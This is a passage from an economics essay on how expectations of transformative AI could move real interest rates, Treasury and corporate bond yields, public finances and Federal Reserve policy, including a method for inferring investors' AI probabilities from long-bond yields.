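Let W stand for capitalists' wealth and κ (kappa) for how much they enjoy having it. Once the economy has settled and consumption is steady, they accept a return of ρ − κc, because part of their reward for holding wealth is the pleasure of owning it. They consume their income from wealth, so c equals the return times W. Combining the two conditions gives

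r = ρ / (1 + κW)

Capitalists accept a lower return as they get richer. Suppose ρ is 4% and κW is one third, which puts the rate at 3%. If AI triples their wealth, κW rises to 1 and the rate falls to 2%, which raises the price of a 30-year zero-coupon bond by about a third. If κ is zero, capitalists care only about consumption, and the rate stays at ρ no matter how much they own.

AI matters in this model because it shifts income to capitalists. Firms add conventional equipment along with AI, so each worker has more to work with and wages rise, even though workers' share of income falls. Unlike Maresca and Chen's model, Caballero's can therefore produce lower rates without making the typical household worse off.

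The real rate falls below its starting level only after firms finish building. While they are building, they compete for savings, which pushes the rate up. Capitalists cut their own spending to pay for the investment, and they need a high return to keep doing so. Suppose short-term real rates rise from 3% to 5% for ten years and then settle at 2%. The 10-year yield jumps to 5%, but the 30-year yield stays at almost exactly 3%, so anyone who looked only at the 30-year bond would see no sign of AI.

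In Caballero's model, the economy can settle with either little AI capital and a higher interest rate or a lot of AI capital and a lower rate, and it may never reach the second state. Between the two, AI lets firms add capital without lowering what each unit earns, and growing wealth reduces the return that owners require, so past a certain point the expansion sustains itself. Reaching that point requires a period in which investors overestimate the returns on AI. If they realize their mistake after firms have built enough capital, share prices fall but the capital and the low interest rate remain. If they realize it too early, investment collapses and the economy returns to its original state. Caballero chose the numbers for illustration, so they aren't a forecast of how far or when rates would fall.

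Research on past inequality supports the assumption about saving. According to Harvard Magazine, households in the top tenth of earners save 10 to 20 percentage points more of their income than other households born in the same decade. *The Saving Glut of the Rich* (Mian, Straub and Sufi, 2020) uses tax records from 1963 to 2019 to trace who ultimately owns the savings that pass through banks and funds. It finds that saving by the richest 1% has risen sharply since the 1980s. The increase was about as large as the flow of foreign savings into the United States, and it raised demand for safe assets by as much.

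*What Explains the Decline in r\*?* concludes that rising inequality lowered the natural rate more than the ageing of the baby boomers did. It argues that saving rates differ less between working-age groups than between rich and poor, and that income has not moved steadily towards any one age group. This conflicts with Lunsford and West's emphasis on the share of people in middle age. Both inequality and the middle-aged share changed slowly over these decades, so we can't tell from the timing alone which mattered more.

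At these saving rates, if AI moved 10% of national income from the bottom nine-tenths of earners to the top tenth, people would want to save roughly an extra 1% to 2% of national income. That is about as much as the forecast rise in the big technology firms' capital spending between 2024 and 2026, so the extra saving might offset the extra investment and leave real rates almost unchanged. The estimate is probably too high, because some people became rich by being thrifty, and a windfall wouldn't make everyone else save as much as they do.

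### If extra consumption stays valuable

Faster growth might also leave the real rate unchanged because people still value extra consumption as much as they did before. One reason could be that people care about how they compare with others. Chow and colleagues consider an extreme case in which wellbeing depends only on the difference between a person's consumption and the average. If AI raises everyone's consumption by the same amount, that difference doesn't change, so people value an extra unit just as much and the real rate stays the same.

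This requires a strange kind of envy, in which spending $1,000 more than the neighbours is as satisfying when they spend $500,000 a year as when they spend $50,000. If people care instead about the ratio of their spending to their neighbours', an extra $1,000 adds less status as everyone gets richer. The growth term in the Ramsey rule is then g, whatever the value of σ, so 30% growth still produces a real rate of about 31%. Chow and colleagues find that growth also raises the rate if people judge their consumption against their own past standard of living.

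New products are a more convincing reason. In 1920 nobody could buy a television or a course of penicillin at any price, so there was less for a rich person to want. Andrews and Farboodi cite models by Paul Scanlon (2019) and Philip Trammell (2024) in which the variety of goods keeps increasing. In a simple version, people spread their spending evenly over all the goods there are and value each in the same way. How much they value an extra unit then depends on consumption per good. If the number of goods grows at a rate m, the Ramsey rule becomes

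r = ρ + (g − m)/σ

If consumption grows 4% a year and the number of different goods grows 2%, the real rate is the same as if consumption grew 2% with no new goods. If the number of different goods grows as fast as consumption, the real rate never rises above ρ, the rate of time preference.

In an objection that Marginal Revolution published in January 2025, Nicholas Decker argued that growth "is not really one thing". He pointed out that televisions have become much better as well as cheaper. If AI improves goods while their prices stay the same, a dollar will buy more enjoyment later than it does now, and people will want to save more. On this view, falling interest rates could be a sign that powerful AI is coming.

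Better goods also make people richer, however, which weakens their wish to save. The balance between the two effects depends on σ. Suppose quality improves by q a year and the official price index misses it. The real rate measured with that index is

r = ρ + g/σ + (1/σ − 1) q

With σ at 2, an unmeasured improvement of 4% a year lowers the rate by two percentage points. With σ at 1 it has no effect, and with σ at 0.5 it raises the rate by four points. Decker's conclusion therefore holds only if σ is above one. The regressions by Chow and colleagues imply a value of about 1.9, which would meet this condition. But if the price index captures the improvement, it counts as ordinary growth and raises the rate.

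A commenter on *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepted the point about new goods but argued that they had historically slowed the fall in marginal utility without reversing it. Low interest rates were therefore still evidence, in the commenter's view, that most investors didn't expect AGI soon. The international data are consistent with this, because past growth also brought many new products and real rates were still about half a percentage point higher for each extra point of expected growth.

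AI could produce new kinds of goods, and the same discussion gave the example of life extension. If treatments that added decades of healthy life went on sale in 2045, money would be extremely valuable then, and people would have good reason to save now. The commenter replied that much would depend on the price. If the treatments were cheap, people would need to save only for the extra years.

### What happens to the effect of extinction risk

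Most of these mechanisms weaken the link between growth and real rates but don't change the effect of extinction risk. A worker who fears losing her wages still has less reason to save if she thinks she will die before she can spend the money. Chow and colleagues find that the effect also holds when new goods keep marginal utility high or when people care only about status. The variance term doesn't change it either, because the hazard h enters the formula separately.

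Uncertainty about the size of the hazard reduces its effect on long-bond yields. If investors think the risk is equally likely to be zero or 2% a year, an average of 1%, the chance of surviving thirty years is about 77%, compared with 74% for a known risk of 1% a year. The 30-year yield therefore rises by roughly 0.85 percentage points instead of a full point.

Saving by the rich can do much more to weaken the effect of extinction risk on interest rates. With an annual extinction hazard h, the interest rate in Caballero's settled economy is (ρ + h)/(1 + κW) at a given level of wealth W. If κW is 1, a hazard of 1% a year raises the rate by only half a percentage point. Capitalists who enjoy owning wealth get part of its benefit before any catastrophe, so the danger gives them less reason to spend it. If they are saving for their grandchildren instead, extinction would defeat the purpose, so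 the risk would discourage saving as much as in the standard model.

In Chen's model, a singularity can lead to extinction or displacement. The possibility of extinction raises the safe rate, while the possibility of displacement lowers it. With the numbers in the main example, the two effects cancel when about 68% of singularities kill everyone. An investor who thinks that half of them would, and that the rest would cut her consumption by a quarter, should accept a lower yield on a safe bond than someone who expects no singularity.

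## Government finances, inflation and the central bank

The safe bond in the models so far is certain to pay what it promises, in money that keeps its value. Treasuries depend on the government's ability to collect taxes, and most pay in dollars that inflation can erode. AI could change both tax revenue and inflation, so Treasury yields could fall while the safe real rate rises, or the other way round.

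### Why Treasury holders are betting on growth

A government pays its lenders out of primary surpluses, which are tax revenue minus all spending except interest. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (Kung, Lustig and Paron, 2026) values the federal debt much as an investor values a company, by adding up discounted future surpluses. Faster growth makes the surpluses larger because revenue responds to growth far more than spending does.

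They assume that each 1% increase in output raises tax revenue by about 1.07%, because higher incomes push people into higher tax brackets. Medicare costs depend mainly on how many people turn 65, and Congress sets much of the remaining budget year by year. Social Security benefits follow wages until a worker retires and only prices after that, so an extra 1% of output adds 0.25% to the program's cost within ten years and about 0.81% after thirty.

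On these assumptions, an extra tenth of a percentage point of productivity growth a year raises the value of the federal debt by $1.3 trillion, or 4%. Kung and colleagues give the resulting fall in nominal yields as 70 basis points in one passage and 101 in another. A 4% gain is consistent with the first figure if the debt has a duration of about six years, and with the second if the duration is four. Either fall would far outweigh the effect of growth on the real rate, which the cross-country estimates put at about five basis points for the same increase in growth. This could explain why Treasury yields have tended to fall when AI companies release new models.

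### A debt-to-GDP example

If d is government debt divided by GDP, r the real interest rate on the debt and g the growth rate of output, then

next year's d = d × (1 + r)/(1 + g) + (non-interest spending − revenue)/GDP

According to Swagel (2026), the director of the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), US federal revenue is 17.5% of GDP this year and total spending is 23.3%. The CRFB (2026), a budget watchdog, puts interest at 3.2% of GDP in 2025, which leaves about 20% for everything else. Revenue therefore falls short of non-interest spending by about 2.5% of GDP. If debt starts at 100% of GDP, and growth and the real interest rate are both 2%, this gap adds 2.5 points a year and debt reaches 125% of GDP after ten years. The table shows what happens if AI raises growth to 3%. Each row from the third onwards adds one complication to the row above it.

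| Assumptions | Debt after ten years, % of GDP |
|---|---|
| Growth stays at 2% | 125 |
| Growth of 3%, revenue exponent of 1.07, spending on its old path | 104 |
| The real interest rate also rises to 3% | 114 |
| The extra output yields only half the usual tax | 119 |
| Spending keeps pace with output | 130 |

In the second row, faster growth lowers the debt ratio by 21 points. About ten points come from dividing the debt by a larger GDP, about ten from spending lagging behind output, and less than one from the exponent being 1.07 instead of 1. Bondholders' gain therefore depends mostly on spending restraint. In the last row, spending is not restrained, and the government ends up deeper in debt than it would have been without AI.

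*How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) reaches a similar result with CBO's detailed projections. In its first scenario, AI adds half a percentage point a year to productivity growth in most of the private sector for thirty years. Debt ends up 39 percentage points lower than the 175% of GDP that CBO projects. Spending growing more slowly than output accounts for 30 of those points, and extra revenue accounts for two.

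Judging by history, Congress would probably spend any extra revenue from AI or return it through tax cuts. Dynan and colleagues find that federal revenue and most spending outside pensions and health care have shown no trend relative to GDP for six decades. Kung and colleagues note that the tax cuts of 2001 and 2003 used up the surpluses of the late 1990s within a couple of years.

### Higher interest costs and a smaller tax base

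The third row of the table overstates the cost of higher rates in the first decade, because the government pays the new rate only on new borrowing and on old bonds as they mature. Over longer periods the cost is still large. According to Fortune (2026), the United States spends $1 trillion a year servicing its debt. Kung and colleagues let the real rate rise one for one with growth in the long run. If they had held it fixed, the gain from an extra tenth of a percentage point of growth would have been $2.5 trillion instead of $1.3 trillion.

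Automation could also move income from wages to profits, which the government taxes more lightly. In Dynan and colleagues' most extreme scenario, annual productivity growth rises by one percentage point, and the whole gain goes to owners of capital in the richest fifth of households. They estimate that the government would collect about 15% of that income, compared with 25.9% if the same households received it as the usual mix of wages and profits. Debt falls by 49 percentage points of GDP at the lower tax rate and by 94 at the higher one.

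Inequality on its own has the opposite effect. When Dynan and colleagues assigned all the gains from the first scenario to the richest fifth but kept the usual mix of wages and profits, debt fell by 49 points instead of 39, because rich households pay higher tax rates. A Treasury investor therefore can't tell whether the budget will improve just from a forecast that AI will widen inequality.

*Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?* (Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash, 2026) adds two costs specific to AI. Better medicine would let people draw pensions for longer, and an arms race could raise defence spending. A once-in-a-generation rise in productivity would cut annual deficits from about 6% of GDP to 2%, but these two costs, higher interest, support for displaced workers and lower taxes on capital could together cancel more than half of the improvement. The Budget Lab at Yale finds that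 debt stops rising relative to the economy only if productivity grows strongly and few people lose their jobs, according to Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026).

### How much of the gain reaches bondholders

Even if the surpluses arrive, a Treasury that promises $100 still pays only $100, so bondholders don't share in them the way shareholders share in profits. Kung and colleagues calculate that one extra percentage point of growth more than doubles the value of the debt. Because the payments are fixed in dollars, that would require deeply negative yields or a collapse in consumer prices. They also argue that bondholders, like option owners, gain from uncertainty about AI. This seems doubtful because good news can add little to the value of a fixed payment that was already likely, while bad news can reduce it a lot.

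Kung and colleagues divide the 101-basis-point fall in yields into 39 points of lower expected inflation, 44 points of lower term premium and 17 points of higher convenience yield, which is the interest that investors give up because Treasuries are safe and easy to trade. If we exclude the inflation part and scale up the 70-basis-point figure, one extra percentage point of expected growth should lower yields by about four percentage points. In the international data that Chow and colleagues collected, real rates instead rose by about half a percentage point. The fiscal effect may well lower yields, as Kung and colleagues find, but it must be much smaller than their full valuation implies.

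Investors may also not think much about surpluses. Delao and Li (2026), in *Beliefs about Government Debt Valuation and Sustainability*, asked bond investors, voters and people with graduate degrees in economics or finance what supports the value of US debt. Respondents gave about 16% of the credit to future surpluses and almost half to two other factors together, global demand for safe assets and the government's ability to keep replacing old debt with new. However, Lustig (2026), in *America’s Risky Debt*, describes Treasuries selling off on bad fiscal news and argues that the premium investors pay for their safety has eroded. If so, good budget news should affect prices more than it did when investors didn't question the government's ability to repay.

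### Prices may rise before they fall

A data centre adds to demand for builders, metals and electricity from the day construction starts. Any savings from AI come later, once companies have reorganised their work around it. In the Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026), Alisdair McKay adds that the savings and the extra demand mostly fall in different parts of the economy, since software that speeds up office work doesn't make it easier to build a data centre.

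Cheaper production should show up first in software prices. These used to fall, but they have been flat or rising since generative AI appeared, according to the Minneapolis Fed. The official software category also includes storage media such as flash drives, which data-centre demand has made more expensive. These may explain about a quarter of the category's price rise between November 2025 and March 2026. European researchers have found lower inflation in industries where more firms use AI, so some disinflation may already be occurring that the national figures don't show.

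Economists expected AI to have little effect on inflation at the start of 2026. In a poll that GlobeSt (2026) reported, 28% thought AI would raise inflation and 13% thought it would lower it by more than 0.2 points. US inflation has since reached 3.7%, according to ABC News' *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh warns of AI 'shock' for economy* (2026), but the war in Iran and the price of petrol explain much of that. Central banks usually ignore price rises they expect to be brief. McKay thinks pressure from AI could last longer, because firms may keep building for years.

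The order in which inflation rises and falls matters to holders of nominal bonds. Suppose investors expect 2% inflation, but AI raises it to 3% for five years and then lowers it to 1% for ten. The payout from a five-year zero-coupon bond would buy about 5% less than its buyer expected, while the payout from a fifteen-year one would buy about 5% more.

How far inflation falls in the second stage will depend on both the technology and the central bank. A central bank that aims for 2% inflation responds to cheaper production by cutting its rate until other prices rise enough to make up the difference. The economist George Selgin has proposed that the central bank instead keep people's money incomes steady and let productivity gains reach them as falling prices. Halperin and his host discussed this proposal in the Mercatus Center interview.

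For bonds the two policies are very different. If money income per person is constant, prices fall at the rate g at which real income grows. With σ at 1, the Ramsey rule then gives

nominal rate = (ρ + g) − g = ρ

Under Selgin's approach, faster growth would leave nominal yields, and so nominal bond prices, unchanged. Under a 2% inflation target, a rise in expected growth from 2% to 4% would push the nominal yield from 5% to 7%, and a 30-year zero-coupon bond would lose 43% of its value. The Fed has shown no interest in Selgin's approach. In the *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference Opening Statement* (September 2026), Warsh describes the Fed's commitment to 2% inflation as unequivocal.

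### Should AI raise or lower the policy rate?

Warsh nevertheless came to the Fed with an argument for lower rates. Late in 2025 he wrote that AI would be a "significant disinflationary force", according to Axios' *Fed officials warn AI's economic costs may arrive faster than benefits* (2026). If firms can produce more with the same workers and machines, the economy can grow faster without pushing up inflation, and the Fed can set a lower rate. Christensen and Rudebusch attribute the same view to Stephen Miran, a Fed governor in 2025.

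A policy rule that the economist John Taylor proposed in 1993 shows where Warsh and Miran differ from Barr, who expects AI to raise r*:

policy rate = r* + inflation + 0.5 × (inflation − 2) + 0.5 × output gap

The output gap is the percentage by which spending exceeds what the economy can produce without strain. With r* at 1%, inflation at 2% and no gap, the rule gives a rate of 3%. If AI raises capacity by 2% before spending changes, the gap is −2% and the rate falls to 2%. Warsh and Miran have this case in mind. If spending on AI instead adds 2% to demand before capacity grows, the rate rises to 4%. Barr's claim is about r*. If r* rises to 2%, the rate is one percentage point higher in each case, so the extra capacity would keep the rate at 3% instead of lowering it to 2%.

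Spare capacity also disappears as households and firms spend their new income. The supply argument therefore supports lower rates for some years, but rates can stay lower permanently only if r* falls. Christensen and Rudebusch read the Miran–Warsh view as implying a lower r*, and the Roosevelt Institute's *What Kevin Warsh Should Consider If He Wants to Lower Interest Rates* recommends that Warsh make his case on that basis. He would then have to explain why r* should fall. Faster growth by itself suggests a higher r*, though r* could fall if the gains go mainly to people who save heavily.

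When people expect productivity gains that haven't yet arrived, interest rates need to be higher, because the expectation raises spending before the gains add capacity. In November, Warsh said AI might keep growth well above its long-run average by speeding up the discovery of ideas (Rugaber, 2026, *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact*). Under the Ramsey rule, such growth would be a reason for a higher real rate.

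In 2026 the Fed has set interest rates in response to demand. In September it raised its rate by a quarter of a point, to between 3.75% and 4%, even though Warsh called productivity growth strong. In October he told a conference in Bangkok that AI was affecting demand before supply. By 1 December money markets had fully priced in another quarter-point rise, according to Morningstar's *U.S. Treasury Yields Rise Amid Wall Street Optimism, Fed Rate Hike Expectations* (2026).

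The greatest danger for bondholders is that the Fed cuts rates too early because it expects AI to expand supply. Alberto Musalem, president of the St. Louis Fed, has warned against basing current policy on the hope of higher productivity later. If the Fed cut rates while demand still exceeded supply, short-term yields would fall but inflation would rise, and investors would probably demand higher yields on long nominal bonds.

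### Nominal Treasuries, TIPS and corporate bonds

The three main kinds of bond share the risk of higher real rates but differ in most other ways.

| Development | Nominal Treasury | TIPS | Corporate bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real rates rise | Price falls | Price falls | Price falls |
| Inflation exceeds expectations | Payments buy less | Payments rise with prices | Payments buy less, but the firm can repay more easily |
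| Public finances improve | Gains from lower risk of default and inflation | Gains mainly from lower default risk | Little direct effect |
| Investment in AI disappoints | Gains if the Fed cuts rates | Gains if real rates fall | Loses if the borrower is in trouble |

TIPS gain nothing from lower expected inflation, which accounts for 39 of the 101 basis points in the estimate by Kung and colleagues. But they are a better holding than nominal Treasuries if the government lets inflation erode its debts, because inflation would not reduce the real value of what it owes on TIPS. Lasting deflation would narrow the difference between the two, because the Treasury repays at least the original principal of a TIPS at maturity.

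The return on a corporate bond also depends on whether the borrower can repay. AI could make many firms more profitable, and so safer to lend to, while bankrupting those whose products it replaces. The firms building AI have themselves become large borrowers. Halperin mentioned a bond sale by Meta of about $27 billion, which he believed was the largest ever by a company with a high credit rating. Lenders to such firms receive only the agreed payments however well AI does, and may receive much less if it does badly. If a bond has a 10% chance of default and would then repay 40 cents on the dollar, its expected loss is 6% of principal. Only the agreed interest can compensate the lender for that loss, because the bond pays nothing extra when the firm does well.

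Warsh has warned that expected returns on AI investment could fall and cause a slowdown. Treasuries would probably gain from the lower interest rates that followed, when AI firms' bonds were most at risk. In a boom, higher real rates would lower the prices of both Treasuries and AI firms' bonds. Investors in AI firms' long-term bonds can therefore lose money whether the technology succeeds or fails.

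## What investors would have to believe for AI to show in bond yields

So far we have reasoned from beliefs about AI to interest rates. Inferring investors' beliefs from yields means reasoning in the opposite direction. This takes some care because investors are never certain about AI, so a single yield reflects both the futures in which AI transforms the economy and those in which it doesn't.

### Averaging prices instead of rates

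The numbers in this example are illustrative and don't come from a published model. An economy has a real interest rate of 2%, the sum of 1% pure time preference and 1% growth, and σ is 1. Investors see a 20% chance that growth will jump to 30% in year ten and stay there. Under the Ramsey rule, the short-term rate would rise from 2% to 31% when the boom began.

Averaging the yields with and without a boom overstates how much a 20% chance of a boom would raise the 30-year yield. If the boom were certain, the yield would be 21.3%, the average of ten years at 2% and twenty years at 31%. A 20% chance of 21.3% and an 80% chance of 2% average out at 5.9%, an apparent rise of 3.9 percentage points.

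But a bond's price is E[M], an average over possible futures of what its payment is worth, so investors have to average prices. With continuous compounding, a 30-year zero-coupon bond that pays one dollar costs 54.9 cents if investors are sure there will be no boom, and 0.17 cents if they are sure there will be one. With a 20% chance of a boom, it costs

0.8 × 54.9 + 0.2 × 0.17 = 43.9 cents

At that price the bond yields 2.74%. The yield has risen by only 0.74 points, less than a fifth of the first answer.

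A yield of 5.9% would put the price at 17 cents. No investor with these beliefs would sell for so little, because she thinks there is an 80% chance that the bond is worth 54.9 cents. Averaging rates fails even more clearly when one possible future is extinction. If extinction were certain, nobody would lend at any interest rate, so the rate in that future is infinite. Even a one-in-a-million chance of extinction would then make the average rate infinite.

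The most that a boom can do is make the bond worthless in the futures where it happens. If its probability is p, the other futures still supply a share 1 − p of the old price. The yield on a zero-coupon bond with n years to run can therefore rise by no more than

−ln(1 − p) / n

For a 20% chance and a 30-year bond, this ceiling is 0.744 percentage points, and the boom in the example already raises the yield by 0.741. Replacing the 30% growth with 60% growth or with extinction would make almost no difference. The table gives the rise in the 30-year yield in percentage points.

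| What may happen | Probability | Averaging rates | Averaging prices | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% growth from year 10 | 20% | 3.9 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 30% growth from year 10 | 50% | 9.7 | 2.30 | 2.31 |
| Growth 3 points higher from year 10 | 50% | 1.0 | 0.85 | 2.31 |
| Extinction by year 10 | 20% | Infinite | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Extinction by year 10 | 50% | Infinite | 2.31 | 2.31 |

In the milder case, averaging rates gives nearly the right answer. An extra three percentage points of annual growth for twenty years leaves the bond's payment with 55% of its usual value, so the ceiling hardly matters. This case also raises the yield more than a 20% chance of explosive growth does. Once a scenario is drastic enough, its probability affects bonds much more than how extreme it is.

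Chow and colleagues make the same point using "risk-neutral" probabilities, which give more weight to futures in which people would value money more. Interest rates depend on expected growth under these probabilities. In the example, the boom has a true probability of 20%, but its risk-neutral probability is below 0.1% by year 30.

The boom raises the 16-year yield most, by about 1.1 points. The 10-year yield doesn't change, because the bond matures before the boom starts. Longer bonds, including the 30-year, lose little additional value, and the loss is spread over more years, so their yields rise less. Extinction by year 10 would raise the 10-year yield most, by 2.2 points.

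The ceiling assumes that AI changes neither today's consumption nor the futures without a boom. In Maresca's account, households compete to own capital by cutting their spending now, which makes money scarce today whatever happens later, so yields can rise above the ceiling. Heavy borrowing by technology firms or a higher term premium could also push them above it. If yields rose by more than any plausible probability of a boom could explain, one of these would be a better explanation than an even bigger boom.

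### From a yield back to a probability

Turning the ceiling round gives the lowest probability that can account for a given rise in yields. If AI has raised an n-year yield by Δ through expected growth or extinction risk alone, investors must put its probability at

p ≥ 1 − e^(−nΔ)

For the yield on a 30-year bond to rise by a quarter of a point, investors would have to believe that transformative AI has at least a 7% probability. The minimum is 14% for a rise of half a point, 26% for one point and 59% for three points. Milder scenarios would require higher probabilities.

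Economists can't observe Δ, however, because nobody knows what the yield would be without AI. Benzell and Fradkin pressed Halperin to say how a given interest rate would change his odds of transformative AI, but he declined to infer probabilities from market prices. He did say that a rise of another percentage point would leave him "pretty surprised and interested". If AI alone caused such a rise, investors would have to see at least a one-in-four chance of something drastic within thirty years. But estimates of r* from the statistical models that Christensen and Rudebusch compare differ by about a percentage point, and an error of that size in the baseline is enough to hide the effect of the same one-in-four chance.

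### What low yields could rule out in 2023

Chow and colleagues' 2023 model correctly averages over possible outcomes. It uses Ajeya Cotra's forecast for the probability that transformative AI arrives in a given year, which is 2% until 2030, 3% until 2036 and 4% until 2052. The model assumes that if transformative AI arrives, humanity has a 15% chance of dying out and growth has an 85% chance of jumping from 1.8% to 30%. The model's real interest rate is 2.8% without transformative AI, and its 30-year real rate is 5.9% with Cotra's probabilities.

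They then tried longer and shorter timelines. In the table, the first and third columns come from their essay and the rest follows by arithmetic. The ceilings use annual compounding, as the model does, which makes them slightly higher than those from the formula above. The last column shows how low the 30-year real yield would have had to be without AI for investors with each forecast to accept the 1.6% the bond paid at the end of 2022.

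| Forecast of transformative AI | Chance within 30 years | Rise in 30-year yield | Ceiling | Yield without AI that would fit 1.6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | About 15% | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.1% |
| 20% by 2043 | About 30% | 1.1 | 1.2 | 0.5% |
| Cotra, about 45% by 2043 | 63% | 3.1 | 3.5 | −1.5% |
| 50% by 2032 | 87.5% | 6.5 | 7.4 | −4.9% |
| 50% by 2027 | 98% | 13.0 | 15.3 | −11.4% |

The effects in the lower rows are large because the chance that AI has arrived keeps growing over the life of the bond. If that chance is 50% by 2032 and the yearly rate stays the same, there is only a one-in-eight chance that AI hasn't arrived by the time the bond matures. The model's results barely depend on whether AI is safe. Raising the chance of misalignment from 0% to 100% moves the 30-year rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%, since both safe and misaligned AI make the bond nearly worthless. The results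 depend more on the chance of a bad economy. Adding a 20% chance that growth stops altogether by 2053 reduced the effect of Cotra's forecast from about three points to 2.1, because people in a stagnant economy would value the bond's payment highly.

Chow and colleagues concluded that investors did not expect Cotra's timeline or anything shorter. The table supports this conclusion. The 30-year real yield was already very low at the start of 2022, at −0.4%, and a yield of −1.5% without AI would have been hard to explain. The two shortest timelines would require yields that no rich country has come near.

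The broader claim, that yields showed transformative AI to be unlikely within 30 to 50 years, is much weaker. An investor who saw a 30% chance of transformative AI within 30 years could have accepted a 1.6% yield if she thought the yield would otherwise be 0.5%, an ordinary figure for that period. Low yields in 2023 were good evidence that investors weren't confident of transformative AI, but it is hard to tell from those yields whether investors saw a 5% chance or a 30% chance.

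Yields on very long bonds don't settle how likely investors think transformative AI is. The essay pointed out that Britain had sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a yield of −2.4% in autumn 2021, and that a 100-year Austrian bond yielded less than 3% before inflation. But the most that a given probability of transformative AI can add to a yield falls as maturity rises, so a 20% chance could add at most 0.45 percentage points to a 50-year yield and 0.22 points to a 100-year one. The British bond is evidence only about high probabilities. If its buyers had seen a 50% chance of a drastic outcome well before it matured, they would have accepted a yield of about −3.8% without AI.

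Shorter bonds are a better test of short timelines, because the same probability can raise a 10-year yield three times as much as a 30-year one. In the Future of Life Institute's *What Markets Tell Us About AI Timelines (with Basil Halperin)*, a podcast interview from September 2025, Halperin said he finds market prices most useful as a reason to worry less about very short timelines. He also thinks transformative AI is more likely than investors do. He told Benzell and Fradkin he put the odds of "things getting really crazy" at 10% to 15% before 2030 and 50% to 80% for some time between 2035 and 2050. The low ends of those ranges add up to 60% by 2050. If most investors agreed, the 30-year yield could be up to three percentage points higher than it would be without AI. It was 2.6% when he spoke.

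### Would bond prices contain what investors know?

Low yields could mean that transformative AI is far off or that investors are underestimating how soon it will arrive. Chow and colleagues preferred the first explanation because of the efficient-market hypothesis, which holds that prices already reflect all public information, so nobody can expect to profit regularly by trading on it. They think the price of a bond is almost certainly wrong, but that nobody knows whether it is too high or too low.

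In 1970 the economist Eugene Fama pointed out that any test of the efficient market hypothesis is also a test of some model of what the right price would be. Likewise, even if markets are perfectly efficient, we need the right model to infer investors' beliefs from yields. If investors expected AI to make most savers poorer, as in Maresca's 2026 model, yields could be low even if every investor expected AI soon and every price was correct. Low yields therefore don't imply that either AI is far off or the market is wrong.

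The evidence that markets notice things early mostly concerns near-term events. In the 1950s Armen Alchian, an economist at the defence think tank RAND, saw that shares in lithium producers had risen by 461% after hydrogen bomb tests while other metal producers' shares were flat. He correctly guessed that the bomb used lithium, and his superiors suppressed his paper. Halperin also told the Future of Life Institute about research by Suresh Naidu and co-authors, which found that shares in companies that stood to gain from CIA-organised coups rose before the coups took place, apparently because insiders traded on leaks. This made him doubt that a laboratory could keep advanced AI secret from investors, though he agreed that secrecy would be easier if AI systems did most of the research.

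In both cases somebody already knew the relevant fact, and that knowledge paid off within months or a few years, whereas nobody knows how fast the economy will grow in 2045.

Readers of the 2023 essay argued about whether Covid-19 was a counterexample. American share prices began to crash on 20 February 2020, two weeks after one commenter's household had started stocking up in case it couldn't go out. Another commenter replied that 21 February was the first day that at least three countries outside China each reported ten or more new cases, so investors may have been waiting for evidence that the virus was spreading. Either way, the delay was only weeks. Investors who were equally slow to notice transformative AI would still notice it long before a 30-year bond matured, unless it arrived almost overnight.

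One commenter made a more damaging argument, that bond prices didn't reflect any view on transformative AI because most traders' heads "don't contain any probability for transformative AI at all", and the few who had considered it controlled too little money to affect prices. That was plausible in January 2023, but it is much less so now that central bankers give speeches about AI and r*. Halperin said that by September 2025 many more people in finance were already thinking about the subject, and some forecasters at financial firms had come to share the optimism about AI found in San Francisco.

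### Whose beliefs set the price

Halperin answers that a price depends on the marginal trader, who is indifferent between buying and selling, and that this trader probably knows more than the average investor because people with good information bet more. Benzell and Fradkin were sceptical. Benzell asked whether the marginal trader might be trading on noise, and Fradkin suggested that this trader would hold a view somewhere in the middle.

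With log utility (σ = 1) and markets in which people can bet on every outcome, the probability reflected in prices is, in theory, the average of everyone's probabilities, weighted by wealth. This is closer to Fradkin's answer. If people who are certain of explosive growth from year ten own 5% of the world's wealth, and everyone else thinks it impossible, the 30-year yield rises by 0.17 percentage points. The wealthiest bond investors don't necessarily know the most about AI, and many of them have spent their careers studying inflation and central banks.

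Committed believers control little money relative to the Treasury market. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose debates with Halperin inspired the 2023 essay, started a hedge fund to bet on rapid AI progress and has said he expects interest rates to rise as bond traders catch on. By September 2025 the fund reportedly managed about $1.5 billion, less than 0.01% of the $17 trillion of Treasuries in private hands when Chow and colleagues wrote.

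### The wait, and the use of the winnings

A few well-informed traders could still correct a price if the bet were attractive enough, but they might wait years for it to pay off. Suppose a trader is right that the chance of a boom is 20%, while bond prices reflect no chance of one. When other investors agree with her, the 30-year zero-coupon bond will fall by 20%. Betting against it earns her a very good return if that happens within a year, but little more than 2% a year before costs if it takes nine. While she waits, a half-point move in yields for unrelated reasons, like the one between February and August 2026, would change the bond's price by about 15%.

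Economists call such obstacles limits to arbitrage. Halperin compared them with election betting, where hopeless candidates can keep implausible odds four years before the vote because betting against them ties up money for so long. He told the Future of Life Institute that both theory and evidence show that markets are less efficient when a correction takes longer to pay off. One reader of the essay added that Jane Street, a trading firm where many people have heard the arguments about AI, doesn't make multi-year bets on interest rates. An employee who wanted to make such a bet would have to leave and raise hundreds of millions of dollars elsewhere.

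A trader who bets correctly on explosive growth would seem to have time to use her winnings, though critics object that a trader who is right about AI will be either dead or too rich for the money to matter. In the example, a bond with twenty years left falls from 67 cents to a fifth of a cent when investors learn that the boom has begun. A trader who bet against the bond collects almost the whole 67 cents while people are still consuming what they did before, so a dollar is worth as much to her as ever until later growth makes it trivial.

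The objection is right about sudden extinction, because whoever still holds the bet on the last day gets nothing. A buyer on the day before would pay nothing for it unless she expected to sell it to someone more frightened, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier day. Chow and colleagues reply that the bet fails only if catastrophe comes overnight and investors see no sign of it first. Some scenarios that AI researchers worry about fit that description.

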